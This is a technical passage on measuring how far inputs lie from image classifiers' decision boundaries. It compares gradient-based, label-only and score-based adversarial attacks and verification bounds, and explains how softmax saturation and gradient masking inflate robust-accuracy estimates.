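The software must treat Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. With two classes, the rescaled gap stays at 1 wherever the input moves, so differentiating Δ as well would give a gradient of zero. The value of the loss doesn't measure progress either, because with two classes it stays at 0.31 until the attack crosses the boundary. An attack like APGD, which shortens its steps when the loss stops rising, therefore needs another measure of progress, such as the logit margin. The division fails when the top two logits are equal.

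Yu and Xu chose T = 1 by experiment. Yu and colleagues later replaced it with the value t* that minimises their bound on the relative rounding error, and called the result T-MIFPE. Before the attack succeeds,

t* = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S)

B = Σⱼ exp(t*(zⱼ − z₍₁₎)/Δ)

S = Σⱼ (zⱼ − z₍₁₎) exp(t*(zⱼ − z₍₁₎)/Δ)

Because t* also appears inside B and S, the attack has to solve for it numerically at every step. This takes little computation compared with a pass through the network. With two classes, the equation reduces to t = 1 + e⁻ᵗ, which gives t ≈ 1.28. The gradient is then only 3.5% longer than with T = 1 and points in the same direction, so the refinement hardly matters here.

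After the attack succeeds, a larger scale always increases the main term of the gradient. T-MIFPE then uses the largest scale that keeps the labelled class's probability from underflowing, but keeps t* at or above 1.

### One gradient at a margin of 50

Multiplying the original two-pixel logits by about 35.7 gives the image (0.7, 0.7) a margin of 50. The margin gradient is then about (107, 143). The losses give these input gradients:

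| Loss | Input gradient |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, exact | (−2.1 × 10⁻²⁰, −2.8 × 10⁻²⁰) |
| Cross-entropy from logits, 32-bit | (−6.9 × 10⁻²¹, −1.4 × 10⁻²⁰) |
| Cross-entropy from clipped probabilities | (0, 0) |
| Logit margin | (−107, −143) |
| MIFPE | (−0.58, −0.77) |
| T-MIFPE | (−0.60, −0.80) |

MIFPE divides the margin gradient by 50 and multiplies it by 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. Multiplying the logits by another factor of 100 would not change the result.

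In exact arithmetic, the gradients of all the losses point in the same direction because there is only one rival class. In 32-bit arithmetic, the cross-entropy gradient loses the labelled class's term and points in a different direction, although the signs of its components happen to be correct in this network.

With three or more classes, the losses give different directions even without rounding. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) compare several losses on an example with logits of 1 for the correct class and 0.2 and −1.2 for the others. They also propose a relative cross-entropy, which subtracts the average cross-entropy over all classes from the cross-entropy of the labelled class. The exponentials cancel, leaving the average logit minus the labelled class's logit, z_y, so the loss has constant derivatives with respect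 to the logits and can't saturate.

The table gives each loss's derivatives with respect to the three logits, including those for DLR and MIFPE, scaled so that the labelled class has −1:

| Loss | Labelled class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Logit margin | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Relative cross-entropy | −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DLR | −1 | 1.57 | −0.57 |
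| MIFPE | −1 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

Multiplying these logits by 62.5 raises the margin to 50. The cross-entropy derivative for the labelled class then becomes exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, while the other four rows stay the same.

Relative cross-entropy is poorly suited to finding the nearest boundary because it raises the scores of all the wrong classes equally. Zhang and colleagues designed it to push the correct class far down the network's ranking, so that the adversarial examples also fool other networks.

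### DeepFool and FAB

DeepFool and the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) work with the margin directly and have no loss to saturate. For l2 distance and one rival class, DeepFool's step to the linearised boundary is

x′ = x − m(x) ∇ₓm / ‖∇ₓm‖²

In the two-pixel network, a single DeepFool step moves (0.7, 0.7) to the nearest boundary point, about (0.53, 0.48), at any logit scale. In a deep network, DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it finds, which may be much farther from the original image than the nearest one.

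Croce and Hein designed FAB to stay closer to the original image. Each iteration works as follows:

1. For each wrong class, compute the linear approximation of its boundary at the current point, and choose the closest one.
2. Find the nearest points on that approximate boundary to the current point and to the original image, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1.
3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, going slightly past the boundary. The point nearest to the original image gets a weight of at most 0.1.
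4. If the predicted class has changed, record the distance, move 10% of the way back towards the original image and continue.

At the end, a short search along the line between the original image and the best adversarial example brings the result closer to the boundary.

Croce and Hein prove that FAB is scale-invariant and returns the same output for classifiers with logits f, αf and f + β, for any α > 0 and any number β. FAB uses only differences between logits and the gradients of those differences. Adding β to every logit changes neither, and multiplying by α changes both in proportion, so the linear boundary stays in the same place. The same argument applies when the term added to every logit varies with the input, like the 3x₁ that sent FGSM in the wrong direction. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but because FAB computes no exponentials, it runs into numerical problems only at much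 larger logit scales than cross-entropy does.

An iteration of FAB takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the network, compared with one of each for PGD. The full version also needs the gradient of every logit, which takes a lot of computation with a thousand classes. A targeted version avoids this by targeting one wrong class at a time. But a single FAB run estimates the distance to the boundary and so gives the robust accuracy at every ε. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB with 100 restarts took 12,093 seconds, while PGD with 100 restarts took 31,900 seconds to cover five values of ε.

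Averaged over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and five values of ε, robust accuracy under l∞ attacks was 58.81% with DeepFool, 46.07% with PGD and 45.47% with FAB. The gap between DeepFool and FAB shows that scale invariance alone isn't enough for a good distance estimate.

FAB can also fail badly. Croce and Hein tested its targeted version on a defence that makes the network's output jump as the input changes. FAB found no adversarial examples, so robust accuracy stayed at the clean accuracy of 79.28%. APGD with cross-entropy lowered it to 39.99%, and a gradient-free attack to 20.44%. On another defence, robust accuracy was 58.13% under FAB and 2.06% under APGD with cross-entropy. Linear approximations were evidently misleading there, while the softmax was not saturated enough to stop an ordinary attack.

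### The neural level sets network in 2025

In 2025, Yu and colleagues ran the same 100-step PGD attack on the neural level sets network with several losses. For comparison, they list the result of AutoAttack, a group of attacks that uses at least 4,900 steps and includes APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with targeted DLR, FAB, and a gradient-free attack.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 79.12% |
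| PGD, DLR | 45.10% |
| PGD, MIFPE | 40.15% |
| PGD, T-MIFPE | 40.12% |
| PGD, logit margin | 40.07% |
| AutoAttack | 39.77% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the logit margin lowered the measured robust accuracy by 39 points, to within 0.3 points of AutoAttack's estimate. This drop and the zero gradients that Croce and Hein counted are strong evidence that saturation caused nearly all of the overestimate.

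The paper that introduced the defence does not contain this mistake. According to Croce and Hein, it reported a robust accuracy of 43.17%, only about 3 points above the AutoAttack result of the time. The inflated figure would have misled someone who tested the network with standard PGD.

The effect was even larger on the network whose logits Croce and Hein had divided by a million. Robust accuracy under APGD was 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% with the targeted DLR loss.

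### Smaller changes on most other networks

Such large gaps are rare among networks trained to resist attacks. The 2025 comparison by Yu and colleagues has 30 rows, each for one network and one type of attack. Leaving out neural level sets, switching from cross-entropy to T-MIFPE changed robust accuracy by less than 3 points in 25 of the other 29. The largest change was 3.8 points. These are typical CIFAR-10 results for l∞ attacks, along with one exception, MMA:

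| Defence | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 63.18% | 60.51% | 60.09% | 60.04% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| MMA (WRN-28-10) | 47.69% | 48.66% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

Even these small improvements may have little to do with saturation. The logit margin can't saturate, yet it left a higher robust accuracy than cross-entropy in 12 of the 30 rows. If saturation were the main problem with cross-entropy, the logit margin should have done better almost everywhere. T-MIFPE's advantage on these networks may instead come from how it weights the wrong classes. Yu and Xu note that underflow can't explain every failure, because many margins are below the underflow limit. They attribute the rest to rounding, but their experiments in different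 formats suggest that rounding plays only a small part in networks with small margins.

T-MIFPE is still an efficient attack. On 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks tested with l∞ attacks, it came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack using about a fiftieth of the steps.

The exception is MMA, a defence that tries to increase each training image's distance to the boundary. T-MIFPE removed saturation but still left a robust accuracy of 47.05%, more than 7 points above AutoAttack's 39.76%, so the main obstacle was evidently something else.

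Earlier results suggest that the obstacle is the choice of target class. On a smaller MMA network, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 50.12% with cross-entropy and 50.26% with untargeted DLR, but 41.74% with targeted DLR. Making FAB targeted lowered its result from 47.18% to 42.47%. An untargeted attack tends to follow the currently closest class, and it can get stuck even when another class is within reach. Targeting the classes one at a time avoids this. Yu and colleagues tested only an untargeted T-MIFPE, so it isn't known how much of the gap a targeted version would close.

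### Imbalanced gradients and flat logits

The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two parts, one that raises the strongest wrong logit and one that lowers the labelled logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) reports that when one part is much larger than the other, the attack follows the larger part almost exclusively, even if the smaller one would lead to an adversarial example.

Suppose the margin is 5. Moving the input in one direction raises the wrong logit steeply, but only by 1. Moving it in a conflicting direction lowers the labelled logit slowly, but could eventually lower it by 10. The margin gradient points in the first direction, so the attack gets stuck at a margin of 4. Rescaling the logits does not help, because it multiplies both logits by the same factor.

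*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) proposes a margin decomposition attack to deal with this. The attack first uses one part of the loss at a time, alternating between the parts over several restarts. It then switches to the full margin loss to finish the search. Because of the restarts, it takes more computation than a single run of PGD. A multi-targeted version repeats the process for each possible target class.

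The paper suggests comparing this attack with PGD and treats a large difference in robust accuracy as a sign of imbalanced gradients. The comparison is informative only if PGD also uses the margin loss, because with cross-entropy a saturated softmax could produce the same difference.

None of these losses helps where the logits are flat, and DeepFool and FAB would divide by zero there. FAB restarts from random points near the image, which works only if the logits are not flat at those points.

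### Networks that average probabilities

Some classifiers average the output probabilities of several networks, or of one network run several times with random changes. Such a model has no single set of logits that determines its prediction, so there is no obvious margin to attack.

Averaging the networks' logits instead of their probabilities can change the prediction. Suppose three two-class networks have margins of −2, −2 and 50. Their probabilities for the labelled class are 0.12, 0.12 and 1, which average to 0.41, so the combined prediction is wrong. The average margin is about 15, so averaging the logits would give the correct prediction. Dividing each network's logits by 10 before averaging the probabilities also corrects the prediction, because it raises the average probability to 0.63. Rescaling the logits therefore moves the decision boundary of models that average probabilities.

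An attacker can keep the averaging and use the difference between the logarithms of the average probabilities as a margin. This margin is zero exactly on the boundary, and software can compute it without underflow when all the networks are confident in the labelled class. But it can still saturate partway through the attack. If two networks have margins of −20 and 30, the average probability is almost exactly 0.5, and small changes to either network's logits barely affect it. The small remaining gradient comes almost entirely from the network with margin −20, which the attack has already fooled.

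Using the average of the separate logit margins as the attack loss avoids this, as long as the attacker checks success with the model's actual averaged probabilities. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, point out that the margin loss for a fixed wrong class is linear in the outputs. The gradient of the average margin is therefore the average of the separate gradients, and a saturated softmax in one network can't remove that network's contribution, as it can with cross-entropy.

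If the model is stochastic, the attack computes its gradient from one set of random samples, but the model classifies the perturbed input with another, which shifts the decision boundary. Däubener and Fischer show that for a linear classifier, the distance to the new boundary along the attack's direction is the shortest distance divided by cos α, where α is the angle between that direction and the shortest path to the boundary. At 60 degrees, the attack has to move the input twice the shortest distance.

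Cross-entropy can be the better loss for randomized models. Croce and Hein tested one such CIFAR-10 classifier, averaging 20 gradients at each step, and measured a robust accuracy of 21.5% with cross-entropy and 24.3% with DLR. They explain that cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class, so the adversarial example is more likely to survive the model's next random change.

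## Locating the boundary without the loss gradient

Attack losses that avoid softmax saturation still need the gradient of the logits, which is zero where the logits are flat. Predicted labels don't depend on the scale or slope of the logits, so a search that uses only labels can find the boundary even where the softmax is saturated or the logits are flat.

### Bisection

Bisection repeatedly halves the segment between two inputs with different predicted labels, each time keeping the half whose ends still differ. In the two-pixel network, take the "bright" image (0.7, 0.7) and the "dark" image (0.1, 0.3). The table gives each tested point as a fraction of the way from the bright image to the dark one:

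| Step | Tested point | Label | Remaining segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Dark | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Bright | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | Bright | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | Dark | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0.40625 | Bright | 0.40625 to 0.4375 |

The true crossing is at 0.412, the image (0.453, 0.535). Each step halves the possible error, so after k steps it is at most the length of the segment divided by 2ᵏ. This segment has an l2 length of 0.72, so 20 steps locate the crossing to within a millionth. After about 24 steps, 32-bit pixel values are too coarse for further improvement.

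The result is a point where the chosen segment crosses the boundary, not the nearest boundary point. Here the crossing is 0.30 from the bright image in l2 distance, while the nearest boundary point is 0.28 away. The gap can be much larger in higher dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the shortest path to the boundary is typically about 1/55. If the boundary is flat, the crossing along that random direction is about 55 times as far away as the nearest boundary point.

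Bisection can also miss a closer crossing on the segment it searches. Suppose the label changes 0.2 of the way along, changes back at 0.3 and changes again at 0.8. The midpoint has the original label, so bisection discards the first half and finds the crossing at 0.8.

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, tested points at fixed intervals instead. This takes more queries but misses a crossing only if the region behind it is thinner than the interval. They searched along 1,000 random orthogonal directions from each CIFAR-10 image and 784 from each MNIST image. On MNIST, adversarial training brought the boundary closer in these directions, but the average root-mean-square change that a Carlini–Wagner attack needed rose from 0.073 to 0.088, so the nearest boundary points had apparently moved away. Distances in random directions are therefore a poor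 substitute for the shortest distance.

Paiton and colleagues add that clipping pixels to the valid range, as He and colleagues did, changes the directions. In a check on 100 MNIST images, no two clipped directions remained orthogonal.

### Boundary Attack

An attack that uses only labels has to find a good direction as well as a crossing. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, proposed Boundary Attack, which starts from random noise that the network puts in a different class from the original image. The attack then walks along the boundary towards the original. Each step has two parts:

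1. Move a short way in a random direction, keeping the same distance from the original image.
2. If the label is still wrong, move slightly towards the original, and keep the new point if the label is wrong there too.

The attack adjusts the length of its sideways moves so that about half of them keep the wrong label, which is the share expected if the boundary is nearly flat over that distance.

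On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Boundary Attack found adversarial examples at a median l2 distance of 0.13 from the original images, the same as DeepFool and slightly smaller than the 0.15 of Carlini and Wagner's attack. But the search is slow. On the ImageNet network ResNet-50, it needed about 1.2 million forward passes per image, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes.

Brendel and colleagues also tested distilled networks, on which FGSM failed completely but Boundary Attack still worked. Distillation increased Boundary Attack's median distance from 1.68 to 1.81 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues describe the results as fairly similar, but the CIFAR-10 distance is about 50% larger. Saturation can't explain the increase, because the attack never uses the softmax. The increase fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that distillation moves the boundary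 moderately farther away.

### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduced the number of queries by estimating the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Away from the boundary, small random changes all give the same label and reveal nothing. At the boundary, about half of them change it, and the labels show which way the boundary faces. The estimate is

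normal ≈ average of φ(x + δu) · u

where x is a point on the boundary, u is a random direction of length 1, δ is a small distance, and φ is +1 if the network misclassifies the changed image and −1 if it doesn't. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Bisect between the current adversarial example and the original image to reach the boundary.
2. Estimate the normal there from at least 100 random directions.
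3. Step along the normal into the misclassified region, halving the step until the label is wrong.

The next iteration starts by bisecting from this new point. For l2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the stopping rule amounts to about 18 halvings.

The estimate is crude but useful. For a flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions, 100 labels give a direction whose cosine with the true normal is about 0.14, an angle of 82 degrees. That is still about eight times the typical cosine for a random direction. Chen and colleagues increase the number of samples as the attack proceeds. They also subtract the average of φ from each label, which reduces the noise when the starting point is slightly off the boundary.

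They compared the attack with Boundary Attack and with Opt, which minimises the distance to the boundary over directions. The table gives median l2 distances for untargeted attacks:

| Dataset (network) | Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| | 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet (ResNet) | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
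| | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

The distances are upper bounds, and a small query budget can make them far too large. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's median distance after 1,000 queries was more than four times its median after 20,000. On ImageNet, the median was still falling after 25,000 queries.

On a distilled MNIST network, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within an l∞ distance of 0.3 for 86% of images after 1,000 queries and 99% after 50,000. Chen and colleagues report that distillation had little effect on the number of queries needed. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images and an iterative gradient attack succeeded on 7.4%.

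Attacks that use only labels can still miss the closest boundary point. Chen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their attack, which uses the exact normal to the boundary, converges to a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. Such a point may be only locally closest. Brendel and colleagues found that ten runs of Boundary Attack on one image ended at two different points, though at similar distances. Classifiers with random outputs also disrupt the bisection, because the label near the boundary changes from one query to the next.

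### Searching over rays

Opt and several later attacks treat the distance to the boundary along a ray as a function of the ray's direction and minimise that function. RayS, an l∞ attack from 2020, considers only directions in which every pixel changes by the same amount, up or down. It searches these directions by flipping the sign of the change in blocks of pixels, starting with large blocks. After each flip, RayS uses one query to check whether moving the current best distance along the new direction changes the label. It rejects the direction if the label stays the same, and otherwise uses bisection to find the new, shorter distance.

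The two-pixel network has only four such directions. From (0.7, 0.7), darkening both pixels reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.2, which is the true l∞ distance. The other three directions don't reach it inside the square. When the margin is linear and the pixel limits don't interfere, one of these sign directions always leads to a nearest boundary point in l∞.

More recent work mostly tries to save queries:

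- *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) combines random directions with hints from substitute models.
- *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the optimisation and can use such hints too.
- *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) is concerned with budgets below about 100 queries, where a poor starting direction is hard to correct.
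- *GuidedRay* (2026) looks for directions that lead to a chosen class.

A substitute model's gradients can also vanish, which would make them useless for guiding the search. The search would then be slower, but any adversarial example it found would still be valid, because the target network's own label confirms each success.

### Scores can saturate too

Score-based attacks use the network's probabilities or logits but not its gradients. Square Attack, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it lowers the score of the labelled class relative to the others. This works well if the score is the logit margin. If the score is a difference between softmax probabilities, 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1 when the logit margin is above about 17. Small changes to the image then don't change the score, so the search has no guidance.

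Some attacks instead estimate the gradient by comparing the scores of two nearby images. If the scores are equal, the estimate is zero, like a vanished gradient.

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, use misleading scores as a defence. For every query, the defended network multiplies its logits by a new random number, for example between 0.5 and 1,000. The labels and the decision boundary stay exactly the same. The researchers attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an l∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on a ResNet-18:

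| Attack | No defence | Factors from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 100% | 43.05% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 17.85% |
| Bandit | 100% | 1.56% |
| NES | 99.48% | 73.03% |

The undefended network has the same boundary and had an adversarial example within 0.05 for every image, but someone who trusted the Square Attack result would conclude that more than half of the images had none.

Dashtbani and colleagues explain that random factors make harmful changes look helpful and vice versa. Saturation may also contribute if the attack uses probabilities, because for an image with a margin of 1, about 98% of the factors between 0.5 and 1,000 would raise the margin above 17.

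Averaging ten queries at each step raised Square Attack's success rate from 40% to 55% when the factors scaling the logits ranged from 0.5 to 10, but only from 36% to 43% when they ranged up to 1,000. If the attacker can see the scaled logits, a scale-invariant loss such as DLR should work better. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that their defence is not effective against attacks that use only labels.

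### Fifty orthogonal directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues combined an optimiser with bisection to study the boundary in many directions at once. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all their networks classified correctly. For each image, the optimiser looked for the shortest change that altered the prediction, then for the shortest one orthogonal to the first, and so on up to 50 directions. The table shows how accurate two of the networks remained after a move of fixed l2 length along one of these directions:

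| Training | Length of move | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 51% | 63% | 79% | 84% |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 2% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 36% | 55% | 65% | 74% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 3% | 5% | 14% | 17% |

A move of 0.25 along the tenth direction still made the ordinary network misclassify about nine images in ten. If the boundary were a single flat sheet and the first direction led to its nearest point, no orthogonal direction would reach it. The boundary around these images must therefore bend or consist of several pieces, unless the optimiser missed the nearest point.

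The researchers then chose 100 random directions within the space spanned by the first few optimised directions, or by as many as all 50, and located the boundary along each random direction by bisection. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added dimensions. The boundary was usually not much farther away between the optimised directions than along them. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie behind narrow spikes in the boundary.

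However, they left out directions in which the crossing had invalid pixel values. For the ordinary network, they kept as few as 40% of the directions. The excluded crossings are probably farther away than average, so the reported distances may be too small.

They also measured curvature for 50 of the images, using networks with smooth activation functions. At every boundary point, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It curved more strongly within the optimised directions than within random ones. Adversarial training made it flatter and moved it farther from the images. The training method mattered much more than the architecture or the accuracy.

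#### When the loss in the denominator is zero

The bisection uses only labels, and the curvature calculation uses logits. But the optimiser that chooses the directions minimises

1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖

where L is the cross-entropy loss and κ sets the penalty on long changes. Taking the reciprocal reverses the usual problem. With two classes, the gradient of 1/L is

∇ₓm / ((1 + eᵐ) L²)

At large margins L is close to e⁻ᵐ, so this gradient is about eᵐ∇ₓm and grows as the network becomes more confident. At a margin of 10, it is about 22,000 times the margin gradient.

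In standard 32-bit code, the loss rounds to zero above a margin of about 16.6. The objective is then infinite, and computing its gradient multiplies infinity by zero, which gives "not a number". In 64-bit code, this happens above a margin of about 36.7. Computing the loss with log1p helps, but in 32 bits 1/L² still overflows above a margin of about 44.

This failure is easier to notice than a zero gradient, but adding a small constant to L to avoid dividing by zero makes it harder to notice. The objective then stays finite, while its gradient can point in the wrong direction or be exactly zero.

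The optimiser also requires the final image to be misclassified. If the code expresses this constraint as a difference between logits, the constraint's gradient doesn't saturate and can lead the optimiser across the boundary. In a two-class network, the loss beyond the boundary is at least log 2, so its reciprocal stays bounded.

Rounding doesn't seem to have stopped the optimiser from finding the boundary on CIFAR-10. It found 50 directions for each of the 100 images, and a move of 0.5 along the first one always fooled the ordinary network. A misdirected gradient could still have led to a first direction that wasn't the shortest path to the boundary. On MNIST, the optimiser found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images. Paiton and colleagues attribute this to pixels that are already close to 0 or 1, but they don't rule out rounding.

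### Lower bounds from the steepest slope

Labels, scores and gradients can all show that the boundary is near, but a lower bound requires information about every point in a region. One approach is to limit how fast the margin can fall. Let G be the largest norm of the margin gradient within a distance R of the image, using the dual norm as before. The margin can fall by at most G per unit of distance, so

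distance to the boundary ≥ min(m(x)/G, R)

With more than two classes, the bound is the smallest such value over all the wrong classes.

This bound, like the first-order estimate, doesn't depend on the logit scale, but it uses the steepest slope nearby instead of the slope at the image. In the earlier example, where a margin of 6 falls at 10 per unit for the first 0.2 and then at 40, the first-order estimate is 0.6, the true distance along that line is 0.3, and the lower bound is 6/40, or 0.15.

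Finding G is the hard part. Multiplying the most that each layer can stretch its input gives a guaranteed upper limit on the slope. But if the stretch is overestimated by a factor of two in each of ten layers, the limit is about 1,000 times too high and the distance bound is about 1,000 times too low.

### CLEVER and its critique

CLEVER estimates G instead of bounding it. It computes the margin gradient at random points around the image, then extrapolates from the largest gradients in the sample using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The method scales to ImageNet networks.

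In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow gives a counterexample. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel to one of 256 levels. Ordinary image files already store pixels this way, so the rounding hardly changes the network's behaviour. But the rounding function is flat almost everywhere, with jumps between levels, and random points almost never land on a jump. CLEVER therefore finds only zero gradients and treats the network as constant, however close the decision boundary is.

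CLEVER's theory assumes a function without jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. The function is then continuous, but narrowing the ramps can make the chance that any sampled point lands on one arbitrarily small. Goodfellow also points out that the gradients of saturated sigmoid units can round to zero, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

CLEVER's developers replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They note that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids a saturated softmax. For a staircase function, they propose ignoring the rounding step in the backward pass and using the gradient of the network behind it. On 100 ImageNet images, with the second most likely class as the target, this gave an average score of 0.102 with pixels rounded to 3 bits and 0.142 without rounding, so the masking no longer raised the score.

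This reply covers the softmax and any rounding steps that the user knows about, but not saturated hidden units, because their flatness carries over to the logits. Weng and colleagues say that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails". The reply also doesn't change Goodfellow's more basic point that CLEVER only estimates a bound and can't guarantee it, since a finite sample can always miss the steepest point.

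### Exact methods and bound propagation

Verification methods examine the whole region around an image without sampling. Mixed-integer programming can give the exact distance for a ReLU network. Suppose that a unit's incoming value a lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its output y = max(0, a) is then equivalent to

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ us, y ≤ a − l(1 − s)

where s is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. A solver looks for the closest input at which the margin is zero or less. In the worst case, each unit that could be either on or off doubles the work. In 2018, Weng and colleagues wrote that exact verification of a network with a few hundred units could take hours for a single input.

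Bound propagation is faster but can underestimate the distance to the boundary. The simplest version computes the range of values that each unit can take when the pixels vary by up to ε. For the two-pixel network with 3x₁ added to both logits, the logits at (0.7, 0.7) are 4.9 and 3.5. The "bright" logit can fall to 4.9 − 7ε and the "dark" one can rise to 3.5 + 4ε, so the margin is at least 1.4 − 11ε. This guarantees there is no boundary within 0.127, but the true distance is 0.2. The bound is too low because the calculation lets x₁ be dark for one logit and bright for the other at the same time.

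The CROWN family of methods keeps each bound as a linear function of the inputs, so the shared term cancels and the bound here is exactly 0.2. If a ReLU unit might be on or off, CROWN encloses its output between two straight lines. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes of these lines to tighten the bound. If that is not enough, it splits the problem into one case with the unit on and one with it off.

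α,β-CROWN runs on graphics processors and can handle convolutional networks with millions of parameters. Whether it finishes depends less on the number of parameters than on how many units could switch within the region. Small regions and networks trained to be easy to verify leave few such units. Large regions around images in ordinary ImageNet networks usually leave too many for an exact answer.

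A third approach lists every linear region of a ReLU network and solves for the boundary in each. The number of regions limits this approach. One hidden layer of 100 units, as in Burfitt and colleagues' smallest networks, can divide a two-dimensional slice of the input space into at most 5,051 regions. In ten dimensions the maximum is about 19 trillion, and in the 784 dimensions of MNIST it is 2¹⁰⁰. Enumeration can therefore draw the exact boundary on a plane through a few images, but it can't generally measure the boundary over the whole cube.

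### Bracketing the distance

An adversarial example gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and a verifier gives a lower bound. Weng and colleagues' results show how wide the gap can be, although their CLEVER score only estimates the lower bound. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average CLEVER score for the second most likely class was about 0.025, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average change of 0.101. On Weng and colleagues' ImageNet network without rounding, the figures were 0.142 and 0.206.

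A verifier can narrow the bracket by bisecting the radius. With guaranteed bounds of 0.025 and 0.101, it would next test a radius of 0.063. A proof of safety would raise the lower bound to 0.063, and an adversarial example would reduce the upper bound to 0.063 or less. Five such tests would shrink the gap from 0.076 to about 0.002, unless the verifier ran out of time.

Brackets also show when an attack has stalled. An attack with a zero gradient leaves the bracket without an upper bound, whereas robust accuracy counts the same image as a success for the network.

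For a few hundred points near the data, an attack on the logit margin followed by a check with HopSkipJump is practical, as is a verifier if the network is small enough. The attack and HopSkipJump are also useful on larger networks, and if their results agree, a masked gradient is unlikely to be the explanation for them.

Far from the data, the softmax may be saturated or the logits flat, so labels are more dependable than gradients. A label-based attack must start from a point in another class. Random noise may not provide one, because a network can put nearly all noise in the same class, but a training image from another class will. Bisection between the original input and that image always finds a boundary crossing. If that crossing is very far from the input, the attack may need many more queries to approach the nearest one.

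Cost matters most for boundary volumes, which need around 100,000 points per network. Suppose a small network can process 10,000 passes per second, counting forward and backward passes alike:

| Method | Passes per point | Time for 100,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, including the final check | 3 | 30 seconds |
| Bisection along one line | 20 | 3 minutes |
| DeepFool | 44 | 7 minutes |
| HopSkipJump, 1,000 queries | 1,000 | 3 hours |
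| Boundary Attack, run to convergence | 1,200,000 | 139 days |

Bisection along one line takes little compute, but the distance it gives is too far above the shortest distance to be useful here. A reasonable compromise is to run FGSM or a few steps of PGD on the logit margin at every point, then run a slower label-based attack on a random sample of the points where the first attack found no boundary within ε. If the slower attack also finds none at any of 1,000 sampled points, then with 95% confidence it would find one at fewer than about 0.3% of all the points where the first attack failed.

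A verifier can turn the volume estimate into a range. Suppose an attack finds a boundary within ε of 2,000 of the 100,000 sampled points, a verifier proves there is none within ε of another 95,000, and the remaining 3,000 are undecided. Then between 2% and 5% of the sampled points lie inside the tube, whatever the logit scale.
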